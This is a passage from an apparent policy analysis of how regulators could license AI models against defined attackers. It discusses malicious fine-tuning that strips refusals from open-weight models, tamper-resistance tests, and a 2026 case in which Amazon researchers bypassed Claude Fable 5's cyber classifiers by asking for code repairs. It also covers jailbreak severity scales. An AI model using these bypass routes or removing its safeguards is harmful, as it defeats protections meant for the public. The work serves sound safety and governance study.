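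Higher bounties could persuade some attackers to sell. In the example with a one-year half-life, a jailbreak that would bring an attacker $100,000 today is worth about $190,000 if kept for 13 months. A company would have to offer at least that much to make selling the better choice, which is far more than the $15,000 maximum in the bounty programme that Sharma and colleagues describe.

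## Attackers who can fine-tune the model or hold its weights

The developer cannot monitor an attacker who holds the weights, ban their account or limit their queries. The definition of the attacker therefore has to limit the computing power, training data, expertise and time they can use to change the model.

According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so a defence can only make this harder. A regulator therefore needs to know what resources an attacker needs to remove an open model's safeguards and what the attacker can do with the model afterwards, since asking whether the safeguards will hold reveals little.

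### The attacker OpenAI simulated

OpenAI had to answer both questions before it released the open-weight models gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b on 5 August 2025. Its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) acknowledges that attackers could train away the refusals or train the models to do harm, and that OpenAI could not revoke access or add protection after the release. Tests of the version it planned to publish would have revealed little about the versions attackers could make from it, so OpenAI itself attacked the larger model.

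*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes an attacker with technical expertise, strong training infrastructure, the ability to collect specialist data, and a computing budget of, for example, "7 figures USD". This attacker can do substantial further training but can't build a model as good as OpenAI's gpt-oss from scratch. That limit makes sense because an attacker who could build such a model wouldn't need gpt-oss.

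The budget is less clear. Seven figures can mean $1 million or $9 million, which covers most of the gap between RAND's crime syndicate and a routine state operation. Training the larger model took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia H100 chips. At $2 an hour, that comes to $4.2 million, so an attacker near the top of the range could pay for the whole training run. Only a lack of expertise, data or money for failed experiments would stop them from building their own model. The definition also sets no limit on calendar time or team size.

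OpenAI carried out the attack with its own training tools, which are probably better than those most attackers have. This gave the test a margin of safety of unknown size.

### What malicious fine-tuning gained

The researchers first trained a version of the model to stop refusing. This version refused almost no unsafe requests and scored as well as the original on general science questions. Refusal training therefore gave no real protection against an attacker who can fine-tune the model, so the argument for release had to depend on what the model could do once it stopped refusing.

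They then tried to make the model as capable as possible in biology, using specialist data and training it to search the web. The model card and the paper compare the results with those of human experts.

| Biology test | Expert score | The model after malicious fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Long questions about creating a biological threat | About 20% | Above the experts; the released version scored zero because it refused |
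| Practical knowledge that is rarely written down | 63% for a strong individual (80th percentile); 80% for the experts' most common answers | Between the two |
| Finding errors in published laboratory protocols | 42% for the median expert | Below the experts |
| Finding errors in unpublished protocols | 36.4% for a strong individual (80th percentile) | Below the experts |

Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement in biology to removing the model's refusals and letting it browse the web. An attacker with far less than $1 million could therefore probably have achieved much of that improvement.

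Fine-tuning the model for hacking helped much less. The researchers trained it on 264 hacking challenges, but its score on professional-level challenges rose slightly, within the margin of error. The original model had never refused these tasks, so there were no refusals to remove. It failed mostly because it managed time badly, struggled with its tools or gave up too soon. It could not complete any of five simulated network attacks without help.

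An attacker can also keep trying. Wallace and colleagues estimate that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional challenge to solve 75 per cent of them. They think this might be feasible for a well-resourced attacker searching publicly available code for flaws, but would probably deter someone trying to stay unnoticed on a live system. The developer of a hosted model might also notice hundreds of attempts, but can't see those made by someone who runs the weights independently and pays only for computing time.

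These results are a lower bound on what a determined attacker could achieve. The training sets were small, the supporting software was simple, and the researchers did not try training the model on the hazardous documents that OpenAI had filtered out of its original training data.

### Why OpenAI released it

OpenAI first compared the altered gpt-oss with o3, a closed model it had judged to be below its "High" risk level. In biology, a model reaches that level if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats. The altered model did worse than o3 on most of OpenAI's own tests, and about as well on average in tests with SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that gpt-oss had not reached the High level in biology or cyber security.

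The other comparison was with DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking, open models that anyone could already download. On most biology tests, at least one of them scored close to gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues accepted that releasing gpt-oss might add a small amount of new biological capability but did not expect it to advance the frontier significantly. Their findings contributed to the decision to release it.

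The comparison with o3 leaves the size of the safety margin unknown. METR (2025), which reviewed the methods under a non-disclosure agreement, described o3 as close to the High threshold because o3 had beaten the expert baseline on three of four biology tests. OpenAI told METR that it had set internal thresholds in advance but did not share them, so outsiders can't tell whether the altered gpt-oss was far below the threshold or just under it. This would matter less for a hosted model, which OpenAI could restrict if somebody found a better attack.

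METR made 17 recommendations, of which OpenAI incorporated nine. Each recommendation had to be feasible for OpenAI within 14 business days. OpenAI said it asked outsiders to review its work rather than repeat it because the fine-tuning was so resource-intensive. That saved money, but it meant that only OpenAI, which wanted to release the model, carried out the full attack. A licensing authority would need the money and expertise to repeat at least part of such a test.

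METR also points out that the test excluded anyone with more resources than the defined attacker. For example, a biology start-up might retrain the model extensively for legitimate research and publish the new weights. Someone with little money or skill could then misuse them, benefiting from work that the definition had ruled out. A regulator should therefore ask about altered versions that others might publish. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) likewise recommends analysing a range of possible variants instead of a single system, and treats tests under adversarial fine-tuning as necessary before an open release.

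### Keeping dangerous knowledge out

Refusal training leaves a model's knowledge in place, so an attacker only has to make the model willing to share it. A developer can instead try to prevent the model from learning the dangerous material. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance*. They filtered biology texts with possible weapons uses out of the training data and trained models from scratch on the rest. Their stricter filter removed 8.4 per cent of the documents in the main stage of training and 9.4 per cent in a later stage. The resulting models did as well on unrelated subjects as a model trained on unfiltered data.

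The researchers then attacked the filtered models with up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text they had removed. A step is one round of adjustments to the weights, and a token is a word or part of a word. The models still did poorly on questions about the filtered subject, whereas attackers had undone earlier defences within several hundred steps or fewer. The effect of the filtering also lasted through fine-tuning on unrelated text, which quickly undid a different type of defence. Most people who fine-tune an open model aren't trying to remove its safeguards, but they may do so by accident.

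The attack took about 17 hours on two chips, which would cost about $100 at $3 per chip per hour. OpenAI's "7 figures" means at least $1 million, which could pay for nearly 10,000 times as much computing. O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 steps is "not a very large amount", since anyone who can run a hundred steps can run thousands more at little extra cost.

They expect good training data to be harder to get than computing power. The data and tests they used cost other researchers more than $200,000 to make, and cover only fairly harmless substitutes for dangerous knowledge. Making genuinely dangerous data might require rarer expertise. A licence that limited the attacker's computing budget but not their data could therefore leave out their scarcest resource. But data is easy to copy, so an attacker who gets a finished collection from somebody else avoids most of the cost of making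 it.

The experiment was also limited to models with 6.9 billion parameters (the learned numbers), compared with 117 billion in the larger gpt-oss, and the tests were mostly multiple choice. A filtered model could still use the missing information if someone supplied it with the question. Adding a second defence made this harder, but no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning and supplied information together. O'Brien and colleagues note that someone who can search for the information could also read it without the model, so the uplift may be small. That argument is more convincing for an expert than for a novice who needs the model to explain the information.

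OpenAI's results with filtering were less encouraging. It removed hazardous material from gpt-oss's training data and roughly halved several biology datasets. Yet the model did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose biology data OpenAI had not reduced in this way. O'Brien and colleagues deliberately erred toward removing too much, so OpenAI's filter may have been less effective because it left enough material for the model to learn from. Both filters would satisfy a licence condition that only required developers to "filter" their data.

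### Defences that fail against a different attack

Developers can also train a finished model to resist tampering. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested 21 open-weight models, including five versions of one Llama model with added defences, against nine kinds of tampering. They ran 40 trials with different settings for each model and attack, and kept the most harmful result in which the model lost no more than a tenth of its score on a general knowledge test. Every model ended above 0.74 on a harmfulness scale from 0 to 1.

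The limit on lost ability makes this result more meaningful because it rules out attacks that leave a model agreeing to every request but too damaged to be useful. However, the scale measures how compliant, specific and convincing an answer is, not whether it would help someone make a weapon. The tests focused on whether models refuse, so they do not contradict *Deep Ignorance*, which concerns what models know.

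A defence's reported strength depends heavily on who tests it. Hossain and colleagues cite a review that found researchers often report that these defences resist thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps, while outside red teams find that the best withstand only several hundred. A regulator should therefore give little weight to a developer's figure until someone else has tried to break the defence.

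A defence can also fail when the attacker uses a method it was not designed to resist. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, 2026) tested two defences against fine-tuning and found that simple attacks without any fine-tuning raised the attack success rate from below 10 per cent to between 16 and 96 per cent. This is another reason to let the red team choose the method. If a licence required resistance to "10,000 steps of fine-tuning", a model could meet the requirement and still be vulnerable to an attacker who used fewer resources.

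### Fine-tuning as a service

Some developers let customers fine-tune a model without giving them the weights. The customer uploads training data, the developer trains a private version on its own servers, and the customer sends it queries. An attacker with this access can change the model's behaviour, but the developer still sees the data, chooses the training method and hosts the result.

The developer can therefore use defences that are impossible for an open release. It can screen the fine-tuning data, adjust the training to preserve refusals, and test or repair the altered model before the customer uses it. It can also keep running separate classifiers on the customer's conversations, since fine-tuning the model does not alter the classifiers.

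Screening fine-tuning data is not enough. A few harmful examples can suppress a model's refusals, and Hossain and colleagues describe research in which harmful training got past the data checks on fine-tuning services. Even harmless data can weaken safeguards, so a model may become unsafe although the customer did nothing wrong and the screening worked. Tests of the fine-tuned model are better evidence of its safety because they don't depend on the developer recognising bad data.

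A licensing rule should specify how many training jobs, examples and accounts an attacker on a fine-tuning service can use, as well as how many queries. It might assume one expert with $10,000, 20 training jobs and 30 days, who knows roughly how the screening works. The red team should attack the complete service with its classifiers running, because they may still block the answers of a model altered to answer everything. If the company exempts some customers from the classifiers, the team should also test what those customers could do.

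If someone finds a new way past the screening, the developer can suspend the service, retest the versions it hosts and delete the unsafe ones. Wrongly approving a fine-tuning service is therefore more like wrongly approving a hosted model than wrongly approving an open release, although the developer can't undo harm already done.

### The best attacker over the model's life

Zhang describes open release as a qualitative change in the developer's relationship with its model. The regulator also loses control, because revoking the licence or letting it expire would stop the developer from distributing the model, but people who already had copies could keep using and sharing them.

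The relevant attacker is therefore the most capable one who will use the model while it is still worth attacking, not the most capable one on the day of approval. Later attackers may have cheaper computing, better training methods, data that others have compiled, and newer AI tools. The test has to allow for these advantages in advance because the regulator can't order a repair once attackers have them.

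A simple calculation shows how much difference falling costs alone could make. Suppose real attackers can spend *B* dollars, the model stays useful to them for *L* years, and the cost of a given attack halves every *h* years. To cover the last year, testers today would need a budget of

B × 2^(L/h)

Suppose attackers have $100,000, the model is useful for four years, and the cost of an attack halves every year. Testers would then need $1.6 million to match what those attackers could do by the end of the four years. On the same assumptions, testing against OpenAI's attacker, who has at least $1 million, would cover a $100,000 attacker for a little over three years. The halving time is invented, and the formula doesn't cover new methods that testers couldn't have bought at any price on approval day. A regulator could add a further margin for those methods, but would have to guess its size.

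How long the model would remain useful to attackers is just as uncertain. They have little reason to use an old model once a more capable open one appears, and the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) puts open models less than a year behind the leading closed ones. At that pace, a release might be out of date within a year or two. But if regulators later refused to license more capable open models, the last approved one could remain the best available for much longer, and a mistake in approving it would do more harm.

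The danger doesn't have to increase throughout that time. Governments can make society more resilient, for instance by improving defences against disease, and software makers can fix the flaws a model can find. Wallace and colleagues call for broader investment of this kind. A regulator may count such improvements when it estimates the harm, but it should not grant a licence on the assumption that other people will pay for them.

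Safeguards on an open model are so weak against fine-tuning that a licensing finding can rely more safely on the model's lack of ability. OpenAI justified releasing gpt-oss on the grounds that the model remained below the High capability level even after its refusals were gone. This argument gets harder to make as models improve. In 2025 Wallace and colleagues warned that even small open models might reach High capability if progress continued at a similar pace, and that safe releases would then probably require new approaches.

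### What the model adds to those already available

Supporters of an open release can reply that a regulator should judge only the *marginal risk*, meaning the danger the model adds to that of technology already available. If an equally capable model can already be downloaded, refusing a licence won't keep that capability from attackers, but it will deprive researchers and companies of a model they can inspect and adapt. OpenAI gave this comparison more weight than in its previous releases because it would have so few ways to intervene once the model was out.

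The reply is strong when the existing model is equivalent, but the comparison has to be between models with the same kind of access. gpt-oss and o3 may pose different risks even when they score about the same on a biology test, because OpenAI can monitor o3's users and withdraw the model. Two open models with equal scores can also pose different risks if one runs on more modest hardware. The larger gpt-oss runs on a single 80-gigabyte chip and the smaller on machines with as little as 16 gigabytes of memory, so they may put an ability within reach of people who could not run a bigger model. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they treated test scores as the only factor, and that ease of use and of fine-tuning might also matter.

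A fair comparison is also expensive. OpenAI did not maliciously fine-tune the three rival open models, and in its own tests it ran them without the web browsing it gave gpt-oss. This probably made the rivals look weaker and exaggerated what gpt-oss added, which was a cautious error. A less careful applicant could understate what its own model adds by attacking its rivals' models harder. The regulator should require the same budget and methods for every model in the comparison.

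The result can also depend on timing. OpenAI at first compared gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek R1-0528, then added Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2 when their developers released them partway through the tests. In the SecureBio tests, the altered gpt-oss scored about 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek's model with browsing. OpenAI relied on the two newer models to conclude that gpt-oss would not significantly advance the state of the art. A regulator that applied this standard might have refused gpt-oss a licence one month and granted it the next, with no change in the model or its attackers. The standard would also give developers a reason to wait for a competitor to release first.

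The most serious objection, as Wallace and colleagues themselves warn, is that many small increases can add up to a large one. Suppose a regulator approves any open model that scores no more than 3 points above the best one already available. If the best model scores 30 on a test where experts score 54, eight successive releases could close the gap without breaking the rule. Stelling and colleagues raised the same worry about company policies.

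A regulator could prevent this by combining the comparison with a fixed ceiling. It could approve a model below the ceiling if the model added little to those already available. The developer of a model above the ceiling would have to show that the danger itself was acceptable, even if a similar model already existed. The ceiling would sometimes block a release that gave attackers nothing new, because they could already download an equivalent model from a country without such a rule.

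## The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 three days after release

On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to stop foreigners from using two AI models it had released three days earlier, and the company took both offline for everyone. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) calls the order the first time the government had explicitly limited the release of a frontier model. Officials acted after researchers at Amazon got past the safeguards on the public model, Claude Fable 5. Anthropic replied that the researchers had obtained nothing dangerous.

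### Testing and release

Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 share one underlying model. Anthropic considered that model's hacking ability too dangerous for the general public, so it gave Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, only to a small group of partners in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity programme. It released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June with classifiers that block risky requests and pass them to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8.

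Before the release, the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute, private organisations and Anthropic's own staff attacked Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) puts the total testing time at thousands of hours, though CyberScoop reported the company's figure as 1,000 hours. According to Anthropic, no tester found a universal jailbreak. CyberScoop noted at the launch that the company did not say whether testers had found partial ones.

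*Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, cites the technical report that Anthropic published with the model and reports that the AI Security Institute developed a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours. Within days, the institute extended it to tasks that the model carries out over many steps. This fits Anthropic's claim only if the jailbreak did not work across a wide range of harmful requests. A licensing authority would have had to ask how wide a range of requests the jailbreak worked on, and whether the safeguards were supposed to withstand a few days of work by specialists.

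### The order of 12 June

Researchers at Amazon, a Glasswing partner and one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a way past Fable 5's cyber safeguards and told Anthropic. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call about something else, and they encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Jassy did so the same day, but added that he was worried about the cyber abilities of every developer's frontier models, according to Herrera and Nolan.

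The next day, officials told Anthropic to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the models. A source familiar with Anthropic told Herrera and Nolan that the company had 90 minutes to respond and no earlier warning. Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026) reports that senior officials told Politico they had spent hours asking Anthropic to work with them and that export controls were a last resort. According to IBTimes UK's *Why Claude Fable 5 Was Banned Worldwide*, White House adviser David Sacks wrote that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had "refused" to fix or remove the model.

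Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 that afternoon. It required a licence before Anthropic could give any foreign person access to either model, anywhere in the world. Ten days earlier, the president's executive order on AI had disclaimed any licensing requirement. According to an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, a notice under the export rules. Those rules treat giving a foreign person access inside the United States as an export, so the letter covered even Anthropic's foreign employees. The company could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for all users that evening.

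Export controls restrict who may receive a technology but set no standard for safeguards, so the letter gave Anthropic no target for a repair. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official in charge of export controls, told a House committee in July that the order had not gone through an interagency review and did not need one.

### Two accounts of the bypass

On the day of the order, Anthropic said that the government had given it only "verbal evidence" of a narrow jailbreak, and that it had seen a demonstration in which the technique exposed a few minor, previously known vulnerabilities. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), published on 30 June, adds that Amazon's technique had led Fable 5 to identify a number of software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them.

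Anthropic then tried the same tasks on less capable models. Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tested, including its smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration. Anthropic concluded that the technique had exposed no ability specific to Mythos. These test results come only from Anthropic.

Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, offers partial support. Anthropic showed her the research report privately, and she believed she was the only outside expert to have read it. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she writes that the researchers used open-source code with known flaws, and new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems but agreed to repair it. The researchers then took several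 manual steps to turn its repairs into test scripts. Moussouris argues that this is everyday defensive work and should not count as a bypass.

Her account also makes the finding look a little stronger than Anthropic's first statement did. A model may recognise a known flaw from its training data, but it has to find a newly planted one for itself. She expects any capable model to behave the same way, though she doesn't report repeating the tests. She also sits on a Commerce Department advisory committee, so she has a connection to both sides.

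The government's technical case is much harder to examine. Lutnick's letter gave no basis for the restrictions, according to NewsTimes' *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026). Sacks wrote that a "highly credible trusted partner" had reported a jailbreak, and that calling it minor was inconsistent with Anthropic's identity as a safety company. Herrera and Nolan report that officials told Anthropic the bypass unlocked dangerous cyber capabilities. The officials felt they had "proof", according to Politico's account, cited in IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*. None of these statements specifies the capability, who might use it, or why it didn't matter that weaker models could do the same work.

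The jailbreak may not have been the only reason for the order. *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) cites a person familiar with the matter who said officials suspected that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Herrera and Nolan also cite a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency was pushing for export controls before Fable 5 came out. The government had approved a list of 111 organisations that could use Mythos, and Anthropic later told officials it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said it quickly cut off a telecommunications company when the government asked.

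CyberScoop reported that Senator Mark Warner questioned whether the government was acting on objective security concerns, given its hostility to Anthropic. But worries about foreign access would explain some features of the order that a jailbreak of Fable 5 does not. The order also covered Mythos 5, which the general public could not use, and Lutnick cited laws on technology that an adversary's military could use for intelligence. The government may have been worried both about members of the public who learned Amazon's technique and about a foreign service that gained access through a trusted partner. Better classifiers on Fable 5 would help only against members of the public.

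### How the models came back

Anthropic sent technical staff to Washington that weekend, but the talks ended on Tuesday 16 June without agreement. Herrera and Nolan cite press accounts that officials wanted guardrails nobody could bypass. Such a demand in effect sets no limits on the attacker the guardrails must withstand. Many security experts think no AI model has such guardrails, and Anthropic had said at the launch that they were probably impossible.

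On 26 June Lutnick let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to its own foreign staff and to a list of approved organisations, including their foreign employees. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), he had decided that appropriate safeguards were in place after his department evaluated "diversion risks", the danger that a product will reach people who shouldn't have it. He reserved the right to change the list at any time. Fable 5 stayed under the controls. Mythos 5, the model with fewer safeguards, came back first, presumably because the government could choose who used it.

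The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Lutnick wrote on X that his department and Anthropic had worked closely for two weeks to "analyze and approve Fable 5" (quoted in Paubox's *Commerce Department lifts export controls on two Anthropic AI models*). That resembles a licensing finding, but it was reached in private talks and so gives other developers no standard to work towards.

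The main repair was a new classifier, which Anthropic trained in cooperation with the government. The company says the classifier blocks the technique in Amazon's report over 99 per cent of the time, and that the few answers that get through may lack the detail an attacker would need. The figure covers only that technique, so it does not show how well Fable 5 would withstand a new one. The classifier also blocks more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

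Anthropic adds that the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". Only Anthropic reports this judgment. If it is accurate, the department's own testers thought highly of safeguards that the department had treated as inadequate in June.

Moussouris considered the repair a mistake. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, she argues that it makes security staff wait for answers from a weaker model, while attackers can use foreign or open-weight models.

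Anthropic soon loosened the restriction. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, released on 1 September, explains that the new model lets anyone search source code for vulnerabilities. It still blocks the same search in compiled programs, because attackers often have no access to the source code. Finding flaws in source code was most of what Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to do. Less than three months later, Anthropic allowed it in a newer model with hacking abilities at least as strong, although it still blocked the writing of exploits.

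### Whether the safeguards had failed

Both sides accepted that Fable 5 had done something its classifiers were supposed to stop. They disagreed about whether that was a failure, because Anthropic deliberately blocks some requests that are probably harmless, which it calls the *safety margin*. Anthropic counts getting an answer within the margin as a minor jailbreak, since the safeguards still block access to the dangerous abilities. On that view, Amazon's researchers had shown that the margin was working as intended. The officials seem to have treated any way past the guardrails as a breach.

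Fable 5 had already returned when Anthropic first published a detailed list of what the classifiers should block. On that list, vulnerability searches are a high-risk use if they find flaws that "are not easily found by other widely available models". The same answer can therefore be a safeguard failure in June and acceptable in December if another company releases a better model in between.

Anthropic protested that recalling a model over a narrow jailbreak would "essentially halt all new model deployments" if the government applied the same standard to everyone. The argument is convincing if the standard was that no jailbreak may exist, but much weaker if officials had evidence of a truly dangerous ability, since few people would object to recalling a model for that.

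A reference adversary would have narrowed the dispute. Suppose a licence had required Fable 5 to withstand one expert with a public account and 40 hours, and had counted the safeguards as broken only if the expert obtained a working exploit that no tool available on release day could produce. Officials would have needed to know how many people Amazon had used, for how long, and what the older models could do. Neither Anthropic nor Moussouris gives the number of researchers or hours. If the researchers started on release day, they had a result within about two days. The attack might have been within the time limit, but if Anthropic's evidence is right, its output would not have counted. CAISI could have checked that evidence in a few days by running the older models itself.

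### Anthropic's severity scale

While the models were offline, Anthropic began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners to draft a way of grading jailbreaks. The result, the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, runs from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* compares the scale with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which security teams use to decide which software flaws to fix first.

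Anthropic scores a jailbreak on four axes and adds up the results.

| Axis | What earns a high score | What earns a low score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Output at an expert's level, or that greatly speeds up experts | Nothing beyond the attacker's existing tools |
| Breadth | One technique works on many targets or kinds of attack | It works on a single vulnerability |
| Ease of weaponisation | Little skill with AI and only a try or two | Skilled prompting and many retries |
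| Discoverability | The technique is public, or nearly as easy to find | It takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret |

Capability gain concerns the attacker's knowledge of hacking, while ease of weaponisation concerns their skill at using AI models. A definition of the attacker also needs to treat that knowledge and that skill separately.

Adding the scores can rank a serious jailbreak below a minor one. Suppose every axis runs from 0 to 4. A secret technique that gives an expert one devastating exploit might score 4 for capability gain, 1 for ease and 0 on the other axes, for a total of 5. A well-known trick that helps a little with many minor tasks might score 1 for capability gain and 4 on each of the other axes, for a total of 13. Anthropic therefore treats the level set by the total as a minimum. Graders may raise it, for instance if a single output is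 dangerous enough on its own, if a fix is unlikely soon, or if the jailbreak becomes worse when combined with another.

If a jailbreak's capability gain is zero, scoring stops and it is rated CJS-0. Anthropic's evidence suggests Amazon's technique should get that score, since every weaker model Anthropic tested could do the same work. If the officials were right that the technique unlocked dangerous abilities, it would score well above zero. The whole dispute would then be about capability gain, and testers could settle it by running the same tasks on other models. But the scale would not show whether Anthropic had broken a promise, because it has no pass mark for a model's safeguards.

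### How the baseline moves

Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. Its first two examples imagine someone jailbreaking a model that month and using it to find the flaw before anyone else could. The jailbreak is severe because no other tool could find the flaw then. In the third example, someone jailbreaks a model today and finds the same flaw. Every security scanner already detects it, so the capability gain is zero and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0, even though the model has done essentially the same thing.

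This makes sense for deciding what to repair first, since an attacker gains nothing from a model that only finds what a free scanner would. It also reflects how quickly the field changes. Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) notes that a capability considered advanced today may later become common defensive practice.

However, a baseline that moves with the tools available to hackers can hide a growing danger from a licensing authority. An attack on a smart card loses points when better tools make it easier, and the card may lose its certificate. A jailbreak also loses points on Anthropic's scale when hackers get better tools, but this makes the model look safer. If five companies released equally dangerous models with equally weak safeguards, a jailbreak of any one of them might count as no gain, because attackers could use the other four.

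A developer can also weaken the baseline as a check by releasing its own models. Five of the eight models that Anthropic named as able to reproduce Amazon's exploit were earlier Claude models. Nobody has suggested that Anthropic released them for this purpose. But a company that releases a slightly stronger model every few months could report a small capability gain each time while the gains add up to a large increase, as can happen with successive open-weight releases.

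A regulator could avoid this by comparing a jailbreak with the tools that existed on the day of approval. Log4Shell would then keep its 2021 score for a model approved then, but the developer might go on blocking requests that any scanner could answer. It would be better to record the jailbreak's gain over both approval-day tools and today's tools. The regulator could use the first to help decide whether the safeguards had met the licence, and the second to judge how urgently they needed repair.

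Discoverability can instead increase over time. Amazon's technique would have scored low on that axis while it was in a confidential report, but much higher once the dispute made the news and people began to describe the technique. A jailbreak's grade should therefore include the date it was assigned.

### Grading a break or defining the attacker

A clear advantage of the severity scale over a reference adversary is that its users grade a technique that already exists, so they don't have to predict how people will attack. They can test what the technique produces, count the tasks it works on and find out who else has it. They can grade an unexpected method the same way, whereas an attacker definition written without that method in mind may leave it out.

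But the scale can't guide a decision about release, because a regulator approving a model in May can't grade a jailbreak that someone will find in June. The developer also can't work out from the scale how many hours of attack its safeguards must withstand. It could aim for "no jailbreak above CJS-2", but would still have to decide how hard its testers should search for one.

Severity is also a poor measure of fault. Suppose a foreign intelligence service spends two years and $10 million on a jailbreak that works on every kind of cyber attack. The result could be critical even though the safeguards were much stronger than the licence required. If a teenager gets past the same safeguards in ten minutes and obtains something only slightly useful, the jailbreak does little harm, but the company has clearly failed to withstand an attacker it should have expected. A regulator who looked only at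 severity would punish the first failure rather than the second, but one who looked only at the attacker might leave the dangerous jailbreak in place because nobody had broken a rule.

In the Fable 5 case, a severity grade would have been most useful for choosing the response. Anthropic promises to start preliminary repairs immediately for the most severe class of jailbreak, such as one that attackers are using to devastate power grids or banks, but it doesn't set a deadline or restriction for each lower level. An agreed schedule of responses might have led officials to require a patch within days for a low-level finding and reserve a full suspension for a critical one.

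### Who should do the grading

Anthropic wrote the first draft of a scale that would have given its own incident a score of zero, based on the evidence Anthropic provided. The principle is defensible, and Amazon, which found the bypass, is one of the partners in the work. But the developer has most of the records and an interest in the result, especially on capability gain, where a score of zero ends the process.

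In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) support the scale and want other developers to join. They object to companies grading jailbreaks of their own models, because a company that boasts about surviving attacks has a reason to play down a successful one. They report that developers contest the severity of findings by FAR.AI, a non-profit led by Gleave that tests models for several developers. They propose that an independent expert hear appeals, and that an outside organisation eventually receive and grade all reports.

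They do credit Anthropic with opening an unusually transparent reporting programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5. Researchers can submit a finding without signing a confidentiality agreement, publish it once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic, and report it to other affected companies. Publication lets outsiders check some of the company's grades. But the programme pays nothing, so someone who could sell a jailbreak has little financial reason to report it instead.

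CNAS would have the government grade jailbreaks. CAISI and the National Security Agency would reproduce each reported jailbreak and test it on models from across the industry. CNAS proposes four axes of its own for the grades: how many kinds of request the jailbreak works on, whether it works in long autonomous tasks or only in single exchanges, how dangerous the answers are, and how many people can obtain it. Distinguishing long tasks from single exchanges is a useful addition because a model that carries out an attack by itself is more dangerous than one that answers a question. Government graders could order access to evidence that a company might withhold, but they would need protection from political pressure, given the suspicions about the government's motives in June.

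Neither proposal includes a score for the harm a repair does to defenders, which was Moussouris's main complaint. A regulator could grade a jailbreak correctly and still order a repair that does more harm than good.

In late November 2026 Anthropic still called the scale an early draft, and neither the government nor another developer appears to have adopted it. Anthropic already uses similar terms for its own models. In its September system card, it reports no evidence of a "critical severity" jailbreak for Fable 5.1, which does not rule out that someone had found one at the level below.

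## How a licence could allow for attacks found after approval

After a regulator approves a model's safeguards, somebody will probably find a new way past them, as Amazon's researchers did with Fable 5. The consequences depend partly on how the regulator worded its finding. The finding can take four basic forms, and a licence can combine them.

| Form | What the regulator finds | What ends the finding |
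|---|---|---|
| Permanent | The safeguards withstand the reference adversary | Nothing, unless the government revokes the licence |
| Dated | They should withstand that attacker until a stated day | The date |
| Reopenable | They withstand that attacker on present evidence | A stated event, such as the publication of a jailbreak |
| Repair-based | The developer can detect and fix breaks quickly enough | Failure to do so, in a drill or in practice |

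A permanent finding takes little work to administer and lets a company plan years ahead. But if a new attack defeats the safeguards, the company can lawfully keep selling the model until the government makes a case for revoking the licence. The public therefore bears the risk of every attack the regulator failed to foresee. The ten-year charters in Representative Jayapal's framework would have nearly the same effect as a permanent finding unless the authority also reviewed individual models.

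### Expiry dates for encryption

*Recommendation for Key Management*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, sets dates after which federal agencies must use stronger encryption. It measures strength in bits. Each extra bit doubles the attacker's work, so breaking a 112-bit method takes about 2¹¹² steps with the best known attack. Agencies may use 112-bit methods to protect new data through 2030. From 2031 they need at least 128 bits, though they may still use 112-bit methods to read data they have already protected.

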